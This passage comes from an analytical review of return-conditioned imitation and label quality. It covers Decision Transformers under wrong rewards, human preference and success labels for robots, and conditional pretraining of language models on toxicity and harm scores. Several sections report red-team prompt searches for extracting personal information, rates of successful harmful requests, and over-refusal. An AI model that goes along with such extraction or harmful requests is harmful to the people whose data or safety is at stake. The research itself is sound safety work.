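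The scores partly support this. On walker-medium-replay, random labels scored 62.0, compared with 53.9 for zeros and 56.3 for true rewards. On hopper-medium-replay, random labels beat zeros by 7 points. On halfcheetah, where all episodes have the same length, they never beat zeros. But random labels did worse than zeros on the two datasets from untrained policies. Negated labels also beat zeros on hopper-medium-replay, which episode length can't explain.

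The choice of recordings also carries information about value. The "medium" policies had already been trained to run forward, and every Meta-World recording came from a controller built for the task, so a policy that imitates these recordings learns much of the intended behavior.

This can't be the whole explanation, though, because halfcheetah-medium-expert mixes mediocre and expert running in episodes of equal length. The two datasets it combines average 40.7 and 88.1. ATAC depended heavily on the labels here, scoring 91.5 with true rewards, 46.4 with zeros and 41.0 with negated rewards. The Decision Transformer scored 78.8, 81.1 and 78.3 respectively. If it had followed its target, it should have scored close to the expert with true labels and close to the mediocre policy with negated ones.

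### The missing falls

The comparison itself is also flawed. For the hopper and the walker, the wrong-reward datasets differ from the original ones in more than their rewards, because Li and colleagues removed the transitions in which the robot falls.

They checked this by training the four reward maximisers on true rewards with the falls removed. Removing the falls changed some results a great deal. On walker-medium, it cut CQL's score from 81.4 to 2.1. CQL scored 2.0 with zero rewards, so its collapse there is no evidence about wrong rewards. On hopper-random, removing the falls raised ATAC's score from 5.6 to 18.8, which accounts for most of its rise to 22.6 with zero rewards.

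They left the Decision Transformer out of this check because it doesn't use the signals that mark the end of an episode. Removing a fall takes away at most the last step of a recording, which should matter little to a method that imitates each step separately. The halfcheetah results are stronger evidence, because the halfcheetah never falls and so nothing was missing from its data. The labels made as little difference to the Decision Transformer there as anywhere else.

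### Does the policy respond to its target?

The remaining explanation is that the trained policy makes little use of the target. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence of this inside the network. A transformer combines its inputs by attention, which gives each earlier item in the sequence a weight, and the weights sum to one. In a Decision Transformer trained on recordings of a simulated four-legged robot, the first layer gave most of the weight to states and very little to return labels.

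A small weight doesn't prove a small effect, and this one came from a single layer on a single dataset. The robot's behaviour is better evidence. For every target tested, the remaining target fell in a nearly straight line to well below zero, which means the robot went on collecting reward long after it had earned what the operator asked for.

Tanaka and colleagues also measured the average gap between target and obtained return, using seven evenly spaced targets on a scale where the lowest is 0 and the highest is 100. A policy that ignored its target would do best by returning 50 every time, for an average error of 28.6. The Decision Transformer did worse than this on halfcheetah-medium, with an error of 36.9, and on the four-legged robot's medium dataset, with an error of 37.3. Its error was below 28.6 on the other ten datasets of this kind, including 7.2 on halfcheetah-medium-replay, so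 it must have responded to the target in those cases, even if imprecisely.

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* reports almost no response to the target return in the halfcheetah environment. Its test is harsher because the targets run up to expert level, even when the data never come near it. On halfcheetah-medium, the Decision Transformer's root mean squared error was 29.2. If the targets were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a policy that always returned 43 would have an error of about 30, and one that met every target up to 43 but never exceeded that return would have an error of about 25. The measured error is therefore close to that of a policy that ignores its target, but even a policy that tracked its target well up to 43 would have most of that error.

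Across the hopper, walker and halfcheetah datasets in that paper, the Decision Transformer tracked its target return best on hopper-medium-replay, with an error of 11.4. Li and colleagues found that wrong labels also reduced its performance most on that dataset. We should expect this if its robustness to wrong labels comes from responding weakly to the target.

The results on halfcheetah-medium-expert are mixed. Tanaka and colleagues found an average error of 17.0 there, so their Decision Transformer did respond to its target, but the one that Li and colleagues trained scored the same whatever the labels. The two groups used different targets and training runs, and their results don't show which difference mattered. It is therefore too strong to say that Decision Transformers generally ignore their targets, since the response is weak and varies from one dataset to another.

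Negated labels are also a weaker test for the hopper than they seem. A hopper that is upright and moving forward earns at least about 1 per step. Suppose the negated target is −30, from a recording that ended in an early fall. Subtracting the negated rewards raises the target to zero after about 30 upright steps. From then on the network receives positive labels, which never occur in its training data. It may still perform well, but that would no longer be evidence that it performs well when given a target associated with an early fall.

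### Why robustness and steering trade off

If a policy chooses the same actions whatever its label, bad labels can't hurt it, and for the same reason good labels can't help it. We can put a limit on both effects at once. Let $J(z)$ be the policy's expected true return with target $z$, and let $\delta$ be the largest change in its action probabilities, at any step, when the target changes. In a task of $H$ steps, two runs with different targets can be made to choose the same actions throughout except with probability $\delta H$. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two returns can differ by at most $H$, so

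$$|J(z)-J(z')|\le \delta H^2$$

Asking for the highest negated label is the same as asking for the lowest true one, so the inequality limits the damage from negation. The same limit applies to what an operator can gain by asking for a high return instead of a low one. When $\delta$ is zero, the damage and the gain are both zero.

Robustness to wrong labels may therefore not be an advantage. Li and colleagues warn that offline methods can reproduce social biases in their data, and that relabelling the data with a different reward may not easily correct them. If someone discovered that the couriers in the data neglect certain neighbourhoods, they could add a penalty to the labels, retrain, and see no change.

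Changing the architecture can make a network follow its return labels more closely. Tanaka and colleagues added an attention layer that covers only the return labels, and also let the current label rescale the features of each state and action. The gap between target and obtained return shrank by 44.6 per cent on the robot tasks and 65.5 per cent on Atari games. On hopper-medium, the modified network scored 93.7 with high target returns, against 67.6 for the published Decision Transformer. Good labels apparently raised the score a lot on a dataset where Li and colleagues found they gave no benefit, although the architecture changed in other ways too.

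On halfcheetah-medium, however, the error fell only from 36.9 to 36.3. Making the network use the label doesn't help much if the recordings contain too little variety.

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* trains a second network to estimate the value of each action, and penalises the policy whenever a higher target leads to an action with a lower estimate. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, this method had a tracking error of 1.2, against 19.8 for the Decision Transformer. The estimates are learned from the rewards in the data, so if those rewards are wrong, a policy that follows the estimates this closely should reproduce the errors.

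### Random noise and systematic error

In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024), Xu, Yang and colleagues studied milder damage than replacing all the rewards. They corrupted 30 per cent of the data with either random noise or adversarial changes, corrupting states, actions and rewards separately. The datasets were small, in some cases 1 per cent of the original recordings. Their Robust Decision Transformer adds three protections to the standard Decision Transformer.

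| What was corrupted | Cloning | Decision Transformer | Robust Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, random | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.5 |
| Rewards, adversarial | 38.9 | 54.7 | 61.5 |
| Actions, random | 26.6 | 38.5 | 56.3 |
| Actions, adversarial | 6.3 | 22.1 | 45.3 |

Cloning doesn't use the rewards, so its score is the same in the first two rows. The Decision Transformer still scored higher than cloning when the rewards were corrupted, while CQL averaged about 4. The Decision Transformer also beat a separate clone when its labels were all zero, so this lead isn't evidence that the labels helped. Xu and colleagues found that a transformer also considerably improved one of the competing reward maximisers, so some of the advantage may come from the network. Corrupted actions did more damage than corrupted rewards, as expected of a method that mostly imitates.

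Random noise in the rewards is also a mild test of a method that uses returns, because much of it cancels in the sum. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 steps in a recording have errors of typical size $e$. If the errors are independent and average zero, the return is off by about $\sqrt{300}\,e \approx 17e$, compared with $300e$ if they all have the same sign. More steps make this difference larger, and more recordings help a network average out the random errors but not the systematic ones.

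A systematic error does harm when it favours some behaviours over others, like the speed label that gave broken parcels the highest score. An error that affects every recording equally only shifts the scale. The harmful errors are hard to repair, even with protections like those in the Robust Decision Transformer. In one of these, the network learns to predict rewards, and when a recorded reward is unusually far from the prediction, the program replaces it with the prediction and recalculates the labels. This can catch isolated mistakes. But if every thrown parcel has a score of 9, the network learns to predict 9 for thrown parcels, so the program leaves those scores unchanged.

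The adversarial rewards don't fill this gap. The Decision Transformer scored slightly higher with them than with random noise. But since it responds only weakly to labels, we can't tell from a good score whether an error was harmless or the policy barely responded to it.

### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would compare a policy that responds weakly to its label with one that responds strongly, using the same recordings. Halfcheetah-medium-expert would suit this because its returns vary widely, its episodes are equally long and there are no falls to remove. Researchers could train the standard Decision Transformer and the return-aligned version of Tanaka and colleagues on true, zero and negated rewards, then test each at a full range of targets. They should also train both on labels that are right for most recordings but wrong for one identifiable kind, since that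 is the realistic error. The training would not take long, as Li and colleagues report about two and a half hours for each Decision Transformer.

If the policy does well despite wrong labels because of the recordings themselves, the return-aligned version should also do well when its target is the highest negated return. If the reason is that the policy responds only weakly to its target return, the return-aligned version should drop towards the mediocre policy's 41 with negated labels and approach the expert's 88 with true ones. The second result looks more likely, because the return-aligned network already tracks its target better on this dataset, with an error of 10.6 against 17.0. Repeating the comparison on hopper recordings cut to equal lengths, with falls treated the same way under every labelling, could test the role of episode length.

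## Can human judgements replace a programmed reward?

In most of the experiments so far, a program computed the rewards. Nobody has a program that can tell a well-folded shirt from a badly folded one in every position, but most people can tell at a glance. Return labels could therefore come from people who judge recordings. This would remove the need to program a reward, but whether it would also remove the value specification problem depends on what these people judge and who tells them how to judge it.

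### Where labels can come from

Researchers in control and robotics use at least six sources of labels.

| Source | Who makes the value judgement | On what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed score | The programmer who picks the measurements and weights | Every situation the program might meet | Before the recordings exist |
| Success flag | A rater with a criterion for success | One finished attempt | After the attempt |
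| Rating of a whole trajectory | A rater | One recording | After it ends |
| Pairwise comparison | A rater | Two recordings or clips | After both exist |
| Ranking by added noise | Whoever assumes that noise makes behaviour worse | No particular recording | Before the ranking |
| Goal state | The operator | The desired end of a trajectory | When the policy runs |

Programmed scores often combine several measurements, such as a robot's progress and the effort of its motors, and much of the value judgement lies in how these are weighted. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, store the measurements separately so they can recompute the reward of any recorded step under other weights. In one version, they multiply each weight by a random factor between ¼ and 4 during training and give the agent the resulting weights. Their agent maximises reward instead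 of imitating, but return labels could be recomputed in the same way. An operator who wanted to change a weight could then relabel the old recordings without making new ones, but could not penalise anything that had not been measured.

An operator has to do very little to specify a goal state. *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) treats the return and the final state as two summaries of a trajectory, either of which can serve as the policy's extra input. The final state leaves out how the system got there. For example, a parcel ends up inside the gate whether the courier carried it through or threw it over.

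*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) introduced D-REX, which ranks behaviour without a human rater. D-REX trains a policy to imitate the demonstrators, then runs it with different amounts of random noise added to its actions and ranks the noisier runs lower. It then trains a reward function to reproduce this ranking and uses reinforcement learning to maximise the reward. The hope is that the differences between clean and noisy runs also show how to do better than the demonstrators. An earlier method, T-REX, does the same with rankings from people.

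*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains. A robot stuck in a corner, for instance, might get free by moving at random. D-REX also assumes that the demonstrators were trying to do the right thing. If most couriers leave parcels out in the rain, a noisy clone does so less reliably, and D-REX ranks it below the clone without noise.

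### From comparisons to return labels

Many researchers prefer comparisons to ratings because, as Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, put it, relative judgements are easy to provide and still rich in information. The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952. It gives each trajectory $\tau$ a score $S(\tau)$ and assumes that a rater prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability

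$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{e^{S(\tau_1)}}{e^{S(\tau_1)}+e^{S(\tau_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S(\tau_1)-S(\tau_2))}}$$

The difference between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first option. Suppose raters compare the courier firm's deliveries and prefer a prompt, intact parcel to a late one in 90 comparisons out of 100. The two scores then differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. If they prefer a late parcel to a broken one in 75 comparisons out of 100, those scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. With the broken parcel at 0, the late one scores 1.1 and the prompt one 3.3. The model also predicts that raters would prefer the prompt parcel to the broken one with odds of 27 to 1, or about 96 per cent of the time, even though nobody compared those two.

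Raters can't compare every recording, so researchers usually train a reward model $\hat r$ that scores single steps, and let $S(\tau)$ be the sum of these scores. Training adjusts $\hat r$ so that the predicted preferences fit the raters' choices as well as possible. The reward model can then score every recording, including those no rater saw. Its step scores add up to return labels, just as programmed rewards do.

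Ratings of whole trajectories need a similar step if the learner needs a reward for every action. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) fit step rewards whose sum is as close as possible to each rating. However, a rating may depend on the order of events. In one of their tasks, reaching the treasure counts only if the agent has already collected a key. The agent's position doesn't reveal whether it has the key, so rewards based on position alone can't add up to the right ratings. They solve this by giving the reward model a memory. Their ratings came from a program because experiments with people are expensive. Return-conditioned imitation can avoid this labelling problem by attaching the rating to the whole recording, but the policy still needs a memory of whether the agent has the key.

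### Order and scale

The raters' choices determine the order of the scores but only partly determine their scale. Adding 5 to every trajectory's score changes none of the predicted preferences, so the zero point is arbitrary. The spacing between scores reflects how often raters agree, not how much better one outcome is. If every rater prefers a delivery that arrives one minute earlier, no finite difference in scores fits the data perfectly, so the learned gap depends on when training stops. The gap between a late parcel and a broken one may be smaller, because some raters would rather have a broken parcel on time.

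An operator who asks for a return of 4 on such a scale is therefore asking for something with no fixed meaning. Kim and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards using the returns of the best and worst trajectories in the dataset. A simpler solution is to ask for a percentile, such as the best 30 per cent of recordings. Let $g$ be any function that preserves order, so that a higher score always stays higher. Then

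$$S(\tau)\ge s\quad\text{exactly when}\quad g(S(\tau))\ge g(s)$$

and the same recordings pass whichever scale the labels use. The deliveries can have the scores 0, 1.1 and 3.3 or the true values 1, 2 and 6, and the best 30 per cent are the prompt, intact ones either way.

This holds for the scores of whole trajectories, but the scale of the step rewards still matters because it can change the order of the totals. Suppose one recording has ten good steps worth 1 each and a spill worth −8, for a total of 2, while another has ten mediocre steps worth 0.3 each, for a total of 3. If the spill is worth −5 instead, the first recording totals 5 and moves ahead, even though the order of the three kinds of step hasn't changed. So somebody has to decide how bad a spill is, even if the operator only asks for a percentile.

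### How well learned scores work

Kim and colleagues tested human comparisons on three groups of simulated tasks: a four-legged robot in a maze, the hopper and walker, and a robot arm that lifts a cube or moves a can. For each dataset, the researchers themselves watched 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips and picked the better clip or declared a tie. This took at most ten minutes for most datasets, and one to two hours for the larger mazes and two of the locomotion datasets. They trained a reward model on these choices, used it to label all the recordings with rewards, and trained a policy with IQL, one of the reward maximisers from the wrong-reward experiments. The results are therefore evidence about the quality of the labels but don't test return conditioning.

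The Preference Transformer paper compared three kinds of reward model. The standard kind scores each step from the current state and action alone. A recurrent network also uses earlier steps. The Preference Transformer, which the paper introduced, uses earlier steps too, and it learns how much each step counts towards the rater's overall judgement.

| Tasks | Programmed reward | Standard model | Recurrent model | Preference Transformer |
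|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopper and walker | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm (success, per cent) | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

With the best reward model, a few minutes of human judgement came close to the programmed reward on two of the three groups. The last three columns use the same human choices, but in the maze the average score more than doubled when only the reward model changed, so the labels depend on the reward model as well as the raters' judgements. The scores are also calculated with the programmed reward, so this comparison cannot show that the human labels are better than the programmed reward.

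In a further experiment with no programmed reward to imitate, Kim and colleagues used 300 comparisons to teach the hopper to do two backflips in each jump. The standard reward model failed at this because it scores single moments, which don't show how many times the hopper has rotated. The hopper learned by practising in simulation, without recordings of the finished trick, and nobody had to define a double backflip in terms of joint angles.

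Kang and colleagues drop the reward model, and their method is closer to return-conditioned imitation. One network summarises each recording as a vector (a list of numbers), and the policy learns to reproduce the recording from its vector. Training also adjusts an ideal vector, moving it towards the vectors of recordings that raters preferred and away from those of recordings they rejected. After training, the operator supplies the ideal vector instead of a target return. Kang and colleagues argue that a single number can carry too little information for complex tasks, and that a policy trained separately on a learned reward may exploit flaws in that reward. They report better results than earlier offline methods, including some that trained on the true reward.

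The policy needs no reward function, but it still depends on the raters' preferences. These determine where the ideal vector lies, and distance from that vector ranks recordings just as a score would. For example, if the raters prefer couriers who throw parcels, the policy will learn to throw parcels.

### Success flags on real robots

The most ambitious use of human labels in this family is *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), in which the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It first learns from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, then improves through its own attempts.

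After each attempt, raters judge several aspects of its quality, and the researchers combine these into one flag for success or failure. A program turns the flag into rewards:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0&\text{at the end of a successful attempt}\\-C_{\text{fail}}&\text{at the end of a failed attempt}\\-1&\text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

A second network learns to predict the return from what the robot currently sees. With $V_t$ for its prediction at step $t$, the program estimates the advantage of the recorded action from the next 50 steps, or about one second:

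$$A_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+49}r_{t'}+V_{t+50}-V_t$$

If the predicted time to success falls from 1,000 steps to 940 over 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 940 + 1,000 = 10, because the robot has made 60 steps' worth of progress in 50. The policy's input includes the words "Advantage: positive" when the advantage exceeds a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. At run time, the operator includes "Advantage: positive" in the input to request positive actions.

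Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the data from the robot's attempts counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts they lowered this to about 10 per cent, because the demonstrations had produced a policy that folded reliably but slowly. The constant $C_{\text{fail}}$, which the raters never see, is another value judgement, since it sets how many time steps a failure counts as. If it were 1,000, saving more than ten steps would justify raising the chance of failure by one percentage point.

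Including the robots' own attempts more than doubled successes per hour on the espresso and mixed laundry tasks, and roughly halved the failures. In T-shirt folding, successes per hour rose by about 50 per cent after two rounds of 300 attempts each, without any human corrections. Two other learning methods trained on the same robot data fell far short of this. But the main baselines had no data from the robots' attempts, so part of the gain may come from the additional recordings rather than their labels.

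*ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison. For each of two tasks, stacking bowls and hanging a key on a hook, the team recorded 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 with deliberate mistakes and retries. They then trained several policies on the same 200 recordings and ran each policy 30 times.

| Labels and how they reach the policy | Bowls stacked (of 30) | Keys hung (of 30) |
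|---|---|---|
| No labels | 15 | 1 |
| Labels in the style of Amin and colleagues, as text | 15 | 8 |
| New labels, as text | 21 | 12 |
| New labels, fed into every layer that computes movements | 27 | 17 |

With 30 runs each, the difference between 12 and 17 could be chance, but the difference between 1 and 17 almost certainly isn't. So labels can make a large difference with real robots, provided the network responds to them. The two bottom rows use the same labels and differ only in how the network receives them.

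Wang and colleagues produced these new labels without anyone rating the quality of the training recordings. They trained a network on ordinary demonstrations to tell whether one camera frame comes more than 30 frames after another. They then compared each frame of every recording with the frame 50 earlier, and labelled it positive if the network's output indicated that the task had moved forward. The method still relies on two value judgements, the choice of ordinary demonstrations and the assumption that getting further through one of them is good. A robot that stopped to let somebody reach across the table would therefore get a negative label. To test the network, people marked the mistakes in separate recordings. Of the frames that the network classed as positive, 98 per cent on the bowl task and 91 per cent on the key task were also positive by the human marks. These percentages are weaker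 evidence than they seem, because only the 20 or 30 frames after each marked mistake counted as negative.

### Is judging recordings a smaller task?

Labels only have to be right about what is in the recordings, whereas a reward function has to be right in more situations than anyone could inspect. Even if all 300 T-shirt attempts in a round had run to the 200-second limit, a rater could have watched them in about 17 hours.

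People also notice things that a programmed reward leaves out. Kim and colleagues found that their own choices between clips often differed from those of a program that picked the clip with more reward. In one pair, the program picked the clip in which the robot was nearer the goal, even though that robot had flipped onto its back.

Changing the definition of success can also take little work. Amin and colleagues decided to count a folded T-shirt as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up, and they started each attempt from a position in which the existing policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time, without new demonstrations, human corrections or code to detect a collar.

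A finite set of labels is also easier to audit. If an auditor checks 100 random labels and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 3 per cent. As with the speed labels, a high target could still select the mislabelled recordings. But instead of a random sample, the auditor can check the recordings that pass the target, which are the ones the policy is supposed to imitate. A reward maximiser may not produce the behaviour that most needs checking until training is over.

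However, an auditor can find only the problems they can see. Kim and colleagues' written instructions describe the goal for the hopper and the walker as moving as far as possible "while minimizing energy costs", but the raters watched videos, which don't show how hard a motor is working. Three-second clips also don't show problems that take longer to develop. Early and colleagues add that memory and known biases can affect how people judge a sequence, for example by leading them to give too much weight to its end. Their labels would then reflect those biases as well as their values.

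Somebody also has to tell the raters what to look for. The instructions for the hopper rank an unsteady landing below a steady one, even if the robot travels further, and use distance to break near-ties. This is a reward specification in ordinary language. It's easier to write than code because a rater can work out what "unsteady" means, but the writer still has to decide how to trade safety against speed. In this experiment, the people who wrote the instructions were also the raters, so they were unlikely to misunderstand or disagree with them. Amin and colleagues also label every human correction positive, which they call reasonable if experts always correct the robot well.

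When raters disagree, a percentile target can make matters worse. Converting scores to percentiles makes their arbitrary scale harmless, but it also discards the size of the majority. If 55 per cent of raters prefer fast deliveries and 45 per cent prefer careful ones, the Bradley–Terry scores differ by only 0.2, which correctly indicates a close call. But an operator who asks for the best 30 per cent of deliveries gets fast ones if there are enough of them, just as he would if the raters had been unanimous.

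On balance, judging recordings is a smaller task than writing a reward function valid everywhere, because it covers fewer cases, but it doesn't make choosing the standards any easier. How much smaller the task is depends on who does the judging. If people rate every recording, the labels don't have to generalise. When a reward model rates most of them, its ratings have to be accurate for recordings that nobody rated, and the maze results show how badly this can fail. An auditor can still check the model by rating a sample of those recordings.

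That advantage shrinks when the policy starts to collect its own data. Each round includes behaviour that the demonstrators never produced, and a reward model trained on the old recordings has to score it. Amin and colleagues have people flag the new attempts as well, and they list this continued reliance on human labelling as a limitation of their system. A reward model that fully replaced the human labellers would need to give sensible scores to whatever the policy did next, the same requirement that made a programmed reward so hard to write.

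## What has training language models on scored text shown?

A language model trains on billions of words, far more than people could rate, so any labels on that text have to come mostly from software. This makes language models useful for studying the effects of a rater's mistakes.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and learns by predicting the next token in existing text. Conditional training uses the same method, but a program first scores each document or sentence and, based on the score, puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learns what kind of text tends to follow each marker. After training, the operator gives the model the "good" marker and lets it continue. This is return-conditioned imitation with the text as the trajectory, the marker as its return label and "good" as the target return.

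### Markers from a toxicity score

GPT-2, an early language model, wrote something toxic in at least one of 25 attempts for 52 per cent of a set of harmless test prompts. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) reduced that share to 3.5 per cent. They scored the text with Perspective, a Google service that rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is.

Training proceeds in rounds. The model first writes continuations of 85,000 prompts, and a program sorts them into five equal groups by Perspective score and gives each group its own marker. The model then learns to reproduce each group's text after its marker, with a penalty for diverging from the original GPT-2. It writes new continuations after the best group's marker, and these join the pool for the next round.

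For comparison, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to maximise the same score with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO reached 4.4 per cent, and its text was less fluent than Quark's. Perplexity, which is higher when a larger model assigns the text lower probability, was 14.3 for PPO, 12.5 for Quark and 11.3 for the original GPT-2.

Perspective supplied both the labels and these toxicity figures, so Lu and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of texts. On the same kind of prompts, people found Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 12 per cent of pairs, and PPO's less toxic in another 12 per cent. Quark also tied with a version of GPT-2 that had extra training on non-toxic text, even though Perspective found a toxic continuation for 36 per cent of that model's prompts. The two measures differ, since a rare toxic continuation counts when the worst of 25 is scored but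 seldom appears in a single pair. Still, readers saw no difference between these two models despite Quark's tenfold improvement on Perspective's measure. On prompts for creative writing, people preferred Quark to PPO, by 15 per cent to 8.

Lu and colleagues say that their models "inherit the biases and limitations of the [Perspective] API". If Perspective scores harmless text in some dialect badly, the best marker will rarely precede that dialect in training, and the model will learn to avoid the dialect. The experiments didn't measure how often this happened.

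### Marking text from the start

Quark corrects a model that has already learned to write abuse. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues added the markers during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns language from scratch. They trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, with a marker in front of almost every sentence or line of code.

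Programs, not people, scored this text, despite the paper's title. A classifier called Detoxify estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic. Scrubadub counted pieces of personal information, such as email addresses and names, and pycodestyle counted departures from the official style guide in Python code. In the last two cases, a sentence or line was "good" only if the program found nothing.

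Conditional training cut the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. Filtering, which discards low-scoring documents and pretrains on the rest, was also effective, and it beat conditional training on code style. But for personal information and code, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method, measured by how far the model's predictions were from those of the much larger GPT-3. A filtered model learns nothing from the discarded documents, whereas conditional training lets the model learn grammar and facts from "bad" text while keeping that text separate from the kind the operator will ask for.

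Korbak and colleagues also tested the usual approach of pretraining on unmarked text and then correcting the model by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller amount of data). On personal information, the model trained on marked text throughout scored 0.0013, where lower is better. A model that switched to marked text halfway scored 0.0018, and one that switched with a tenth of the text left did worse still. Marking the text from the start also made the model more resistant to attack. Another language model, searching for prompts that would extract personal information, needed ten rounds to bring it to the level that the fine-tuned model reached after one.

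Korbak and colleagues conclude that it is better for a model never to learn bad behaviour than to unlearn it. But the model trained with markers throughout also had at least twice as much labelled text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of the extra labels. They also tried reinforcement learning for the fine-tuning stage, but left it out because the results weren't competitive.

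The three programs that labelled the training text also graded the finished models, which hides the programs' mistakes. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 sentences are offensive, and that a classifier catches 15 of them but also flags 50 harmless ones. That leaves 935 sentences labelled "good", 5 of them offensive. A model that imitates these sentences perfectly is offensive about 0.5 per cent of the time, instead of 2 per cent. But the classifier gives it a perfect score, because it misses the same kind of sentence again.

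Some of the mistakes come from the scoring rules themselves. Scrubadub counts the names of people, places and organisations as personal information, so it treats a sentence about Napoleon at Waterloo as a leak. A model trained on these labels learns that "good" text avoids naming historical figures as well as giving home addresses. Pycodestyle checks the style of code but not whether it works, so its labels could not have prevented the conditionally trained model from doing worse than the ordinary one on a test of programming problems.

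### Tagging only the harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scaled the idea up to a 1.7-billion-parameter model and inserted a tag only into harmful passages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated a sample of web text for harm on a scale from 0 to 5. Two cheaper models then rated the rest, and Maini and colleagues used the higher score.

While the model writes, a program considers several continuations at each step and discards the half that the model is most likely to follow with the harm tag, rather than having the operator ask for a "good" marker. Maini and colleagues combined this method with large amounts of synthetic text and measured how often harmful requests succeeded after the model was fine-tuned on harmless school mathematics.

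| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8 |
| Only passages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8 |
| With harmful passages rewritten in an educational style | 33.6 |
| The same, plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1 |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0 |
| The same, plus harm tags | about 8 |

Removing all the harmful text made the model easier to misuse, perhaps because it had never seen how to respond to harmful requests. This is consistent with Korbak and colleagues' view that bad text belongs in the training data as long as it is labeled.

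When Maini and colleagues instead added the tags only during fine-tuning, after standard pretraining, about 30 per cent of harmful requests succeeded. They take the gap between this and the 8 per cent with tags in pretraining as evidence for early tagging. But if "standard" pretraining lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral education, much of the gap is due to those additions, which had brought the figure down to 20 per cent without any tags.

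Taking the higher of two harm scores leaves fewer harmful passages untagged but tags more harmless ones. A model trained on these labels should therefore refuse too many requests. The paper is inconsistent on whether this happens. Its introduction mentions modest over-refusal, but a test on 300 harmless requests that only sound harmful found no such effect. Passages that both raters miss are a more serious problem. The model learns them as safe text, so the program that avoids the tag won't steer away from them.

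### Does feedback in words remove the reward?

A marker with two or five values leaves out most of what a rater could say about a text. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced the marker with a written comment in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*. The model trains on its own answers, each preceded by a comment such as "correct but verbose". To get a good answer, the operator puts the desired comment before the question.

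The rater was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and the model in training was Qwen2.5-7B. As in Quark, the model then wrote new answers in response to positive comments, received fresh comments on them, and trained again. GPT-5-nano also gave each answer a numerical score, which Luo and colleagues used to train a second copy with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. On five mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 27.0 per cent to 38.7 per cent with comments and 38.4 per cent with GRPO. These benchmarks have known answers, so measuring accuracy didn't depend on GPT-5-nano's judgement.

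Most of the improvement came from the repeated rounds. Training on comments about only the original model's answers gave an accuracy of 28.8 per cent, lower than the 30.4 per cent from fine-tuning on the correct answers.

The trained model also responded strongly to the comment, unlike many Decision Transformers, which barely respond to their targets. On one benchmark, the original model got 63.8 per cent of the problems right. The trained model got 68.5 per cent right when the operator asked for answers that would earn praise and 17.1 per cent when the operator asked for answers that would earn harsh criticism, so asking for bad work lowered accuracy far more than asking for good work raised it.

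Whether the reward has gone can be read off the formula for the ideal policy. Let $x$ be the question, $o$ an answer and $c^+$ the comment that the operator wants. Then

$$\pi(o\mid x,c^+)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid x)\;p_{\text{env}}(c^+\mid x,o)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $p_{\text{env}}$ is the probability that the rater would make that comment. This is the earlier formula for return labels with a sentence in place of the number. Luo and colleagues themselves derive the reward that this implies, which is the logarithm of $p_{\text{env}}(c^+\mid x,o)$. The rater's habits and the operator's choice of comment together do the work of a reward function.

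So verbal feedback changes the form of the reward. This has a practical advantage, because a rater who gives a single number has to weigh everything at once. Luo and colleagues point out that a redundant but correct answer and a compact one full of typos could both score 0.8. In the delivery example, the speed labels gave the operator no way to ask for speed without breakage. A comment such as "very fast, but the vase is in pieces" would have made that request possible, and nobody would have had to weigh speed against care before making it, though the rater would still have had to mention the vase.

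The experiment still used numbers. Luo and colleagues used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as positive. They also needed the right answers to discard problems that the model always or never solved.

Luo and colleagues found one case where the rater's praise was misleading. GPT-5-nano often praised answers for being concise. When the model trained on answers to these comments, its answers became shorter from round to round and training became unstable. The shorter answers received more praise for brevity, and the next round of training reinforced it. Luo and colleagues fixed this by removing comments about length, after which answers grew longer. They chose this remedy because they knew that long chains of reasoning help with mathematics, which the praise for brevity didn't reflect.

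### Good enough or the highest rating

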